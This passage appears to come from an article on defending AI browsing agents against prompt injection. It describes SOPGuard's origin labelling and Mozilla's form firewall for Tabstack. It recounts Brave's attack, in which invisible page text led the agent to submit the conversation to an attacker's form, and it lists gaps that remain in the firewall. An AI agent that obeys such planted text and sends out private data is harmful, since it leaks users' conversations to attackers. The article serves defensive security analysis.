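Money probably does matter for the work the laboratories publish most about. OpenAI's attacker is a frontier model, and OpenAI names computing power and access to its models' inner workings as its advantages. Anthropic paid for professional attacks and 129 environments to run them in. Willison adds that OpenAI can watch its entire user base for new attacks and block them quickly. Perplexity can do this for Comet too, since the conversations run on its servers, but it has fewer users and so probably sees fewer attacks.

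Limits outside the model can take far fewer resources. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, by five researchers from Duke, Stanford and Berkeley, presents SOPGuard, a limit of this kind added to the open-source agentic browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from, and text the agent writes based on that material keeps the label. Before the agent types anything into a page, the browser compares the labels with the page's origin and asks the user to approve any mismatch.

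If Anna's assistant read her mail and then tried to post part of it under a hotel review, the browser would stop and ask her, because the mail provider's label would not match the booking site. This is more flexible than Trail of Bits' proposal, under which an assistant that has read two sites can't contact any site at all.

In the researchers' benchmark, SOPGuard reduced leaks between sites to zero. Running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%, and the agent completed ordinary tasks about as well as before. The leak figure excludes transfers that someone approved, so in everyday use the protection would depend on people reading the warnings. Any of the firms in the table could handle the extra computing.

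### A form firewall in Mozilla's Tabstack

Tabstack is a service from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that lets developers' AI agents browse and act on the web. It is not a consumer browser, but its agent also faces prompt injection. In May 2026 Brave's researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page that contained invisible text. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reports that the agent instead opened a form on the researchers' site, filled it with the conversation so far and submitted it without asking for confirmation. Developers could set a guardrail, a written instruction limiting what the agent may do, but there was none by default. Brave and Mozilla have both published accounts of the flaw.

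Brave reported the flaw on 13 May. Mozilla confirmed it the next day and deployed a fix on 1 June. Brave tested the fix before publishing, and Mozilla confirmed that Brave's account was accurate.

Mozilla assumed that text on a page would sometimes fool the model, and tried to stop a fooled model from sending data out. It chose not to search pages for malicious text because it doesn't expect that approach to succeed. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes a firewall that now sits between the agent's decisions and the browser. For each form, the firewall checks what kind of field the agent wants to fill, where the value came from and whether a person has approved it.

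The agent may still use search boxes, date pickers and similar controls. It may not fill in free text or sensitive fields by itself, or submit a form containing data that it entered without approval. The firewall therefore acts before any private data reaches the page, as Dia's review does.

An attacker could label a field that collects data as a search box, so Mozilla added another rule. The agent may submit forms, even harmless-looking ones, only to the site it is on, and if the software can't determine which site that is, it blocks the submission. The firewall reports the reason for a block to the developer but not to the model, so a hostile page can't make the agent argue for turning the firewall off.

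Brave's attack fails at several of these points regardless of how its text is worded, because the form asked for free text, nobody had approved the data, and the agent had chosen the site itself. Mozilla also marks page text as external content and removes older page text from the conversation, but those measures depend partly on the model's behaviour.

Some attacks may still work. The same-site rule does little if the agent is already on the attacker's page, because a fake search box there would belong to the attacker. The check on where a value came from may cover this case, but Mozilla doesn't explain how. Mozilla also treats a starting address supplied by the developer as consent to interact with that site, which could help an attacker whose page the agent was sent to read. The firewall covers forms, but Mozilla describes no rule about addresses that the agent composes, which HashJack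 and several other attacks on Comet used. Brave confirmed that its own attack no longer worked, but neither company reports wider tests by outsiders.

Mozilla took 19 days to do this, about as long as Perplexity took to block Brave's Reddit attack. Mozilla's main change was a set of fixed rules that apply however an attack is worded, and writing them did not require training a model or an automated attacker. Perplexity or Opera could add similar rules, whichever laboratory's model they use.

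The rules make Tabstack's agent less useful, because by default it can no longer complete a contact form on a site it found itself. Developers can allow this by listing trusted sites with each request, but both the page and the form's destination must be on the list. They can also turn the firewall off after a warning. A developer can plan the list in advance, but someone using Comet or Neon would have to decide about each site in the middle of a task.
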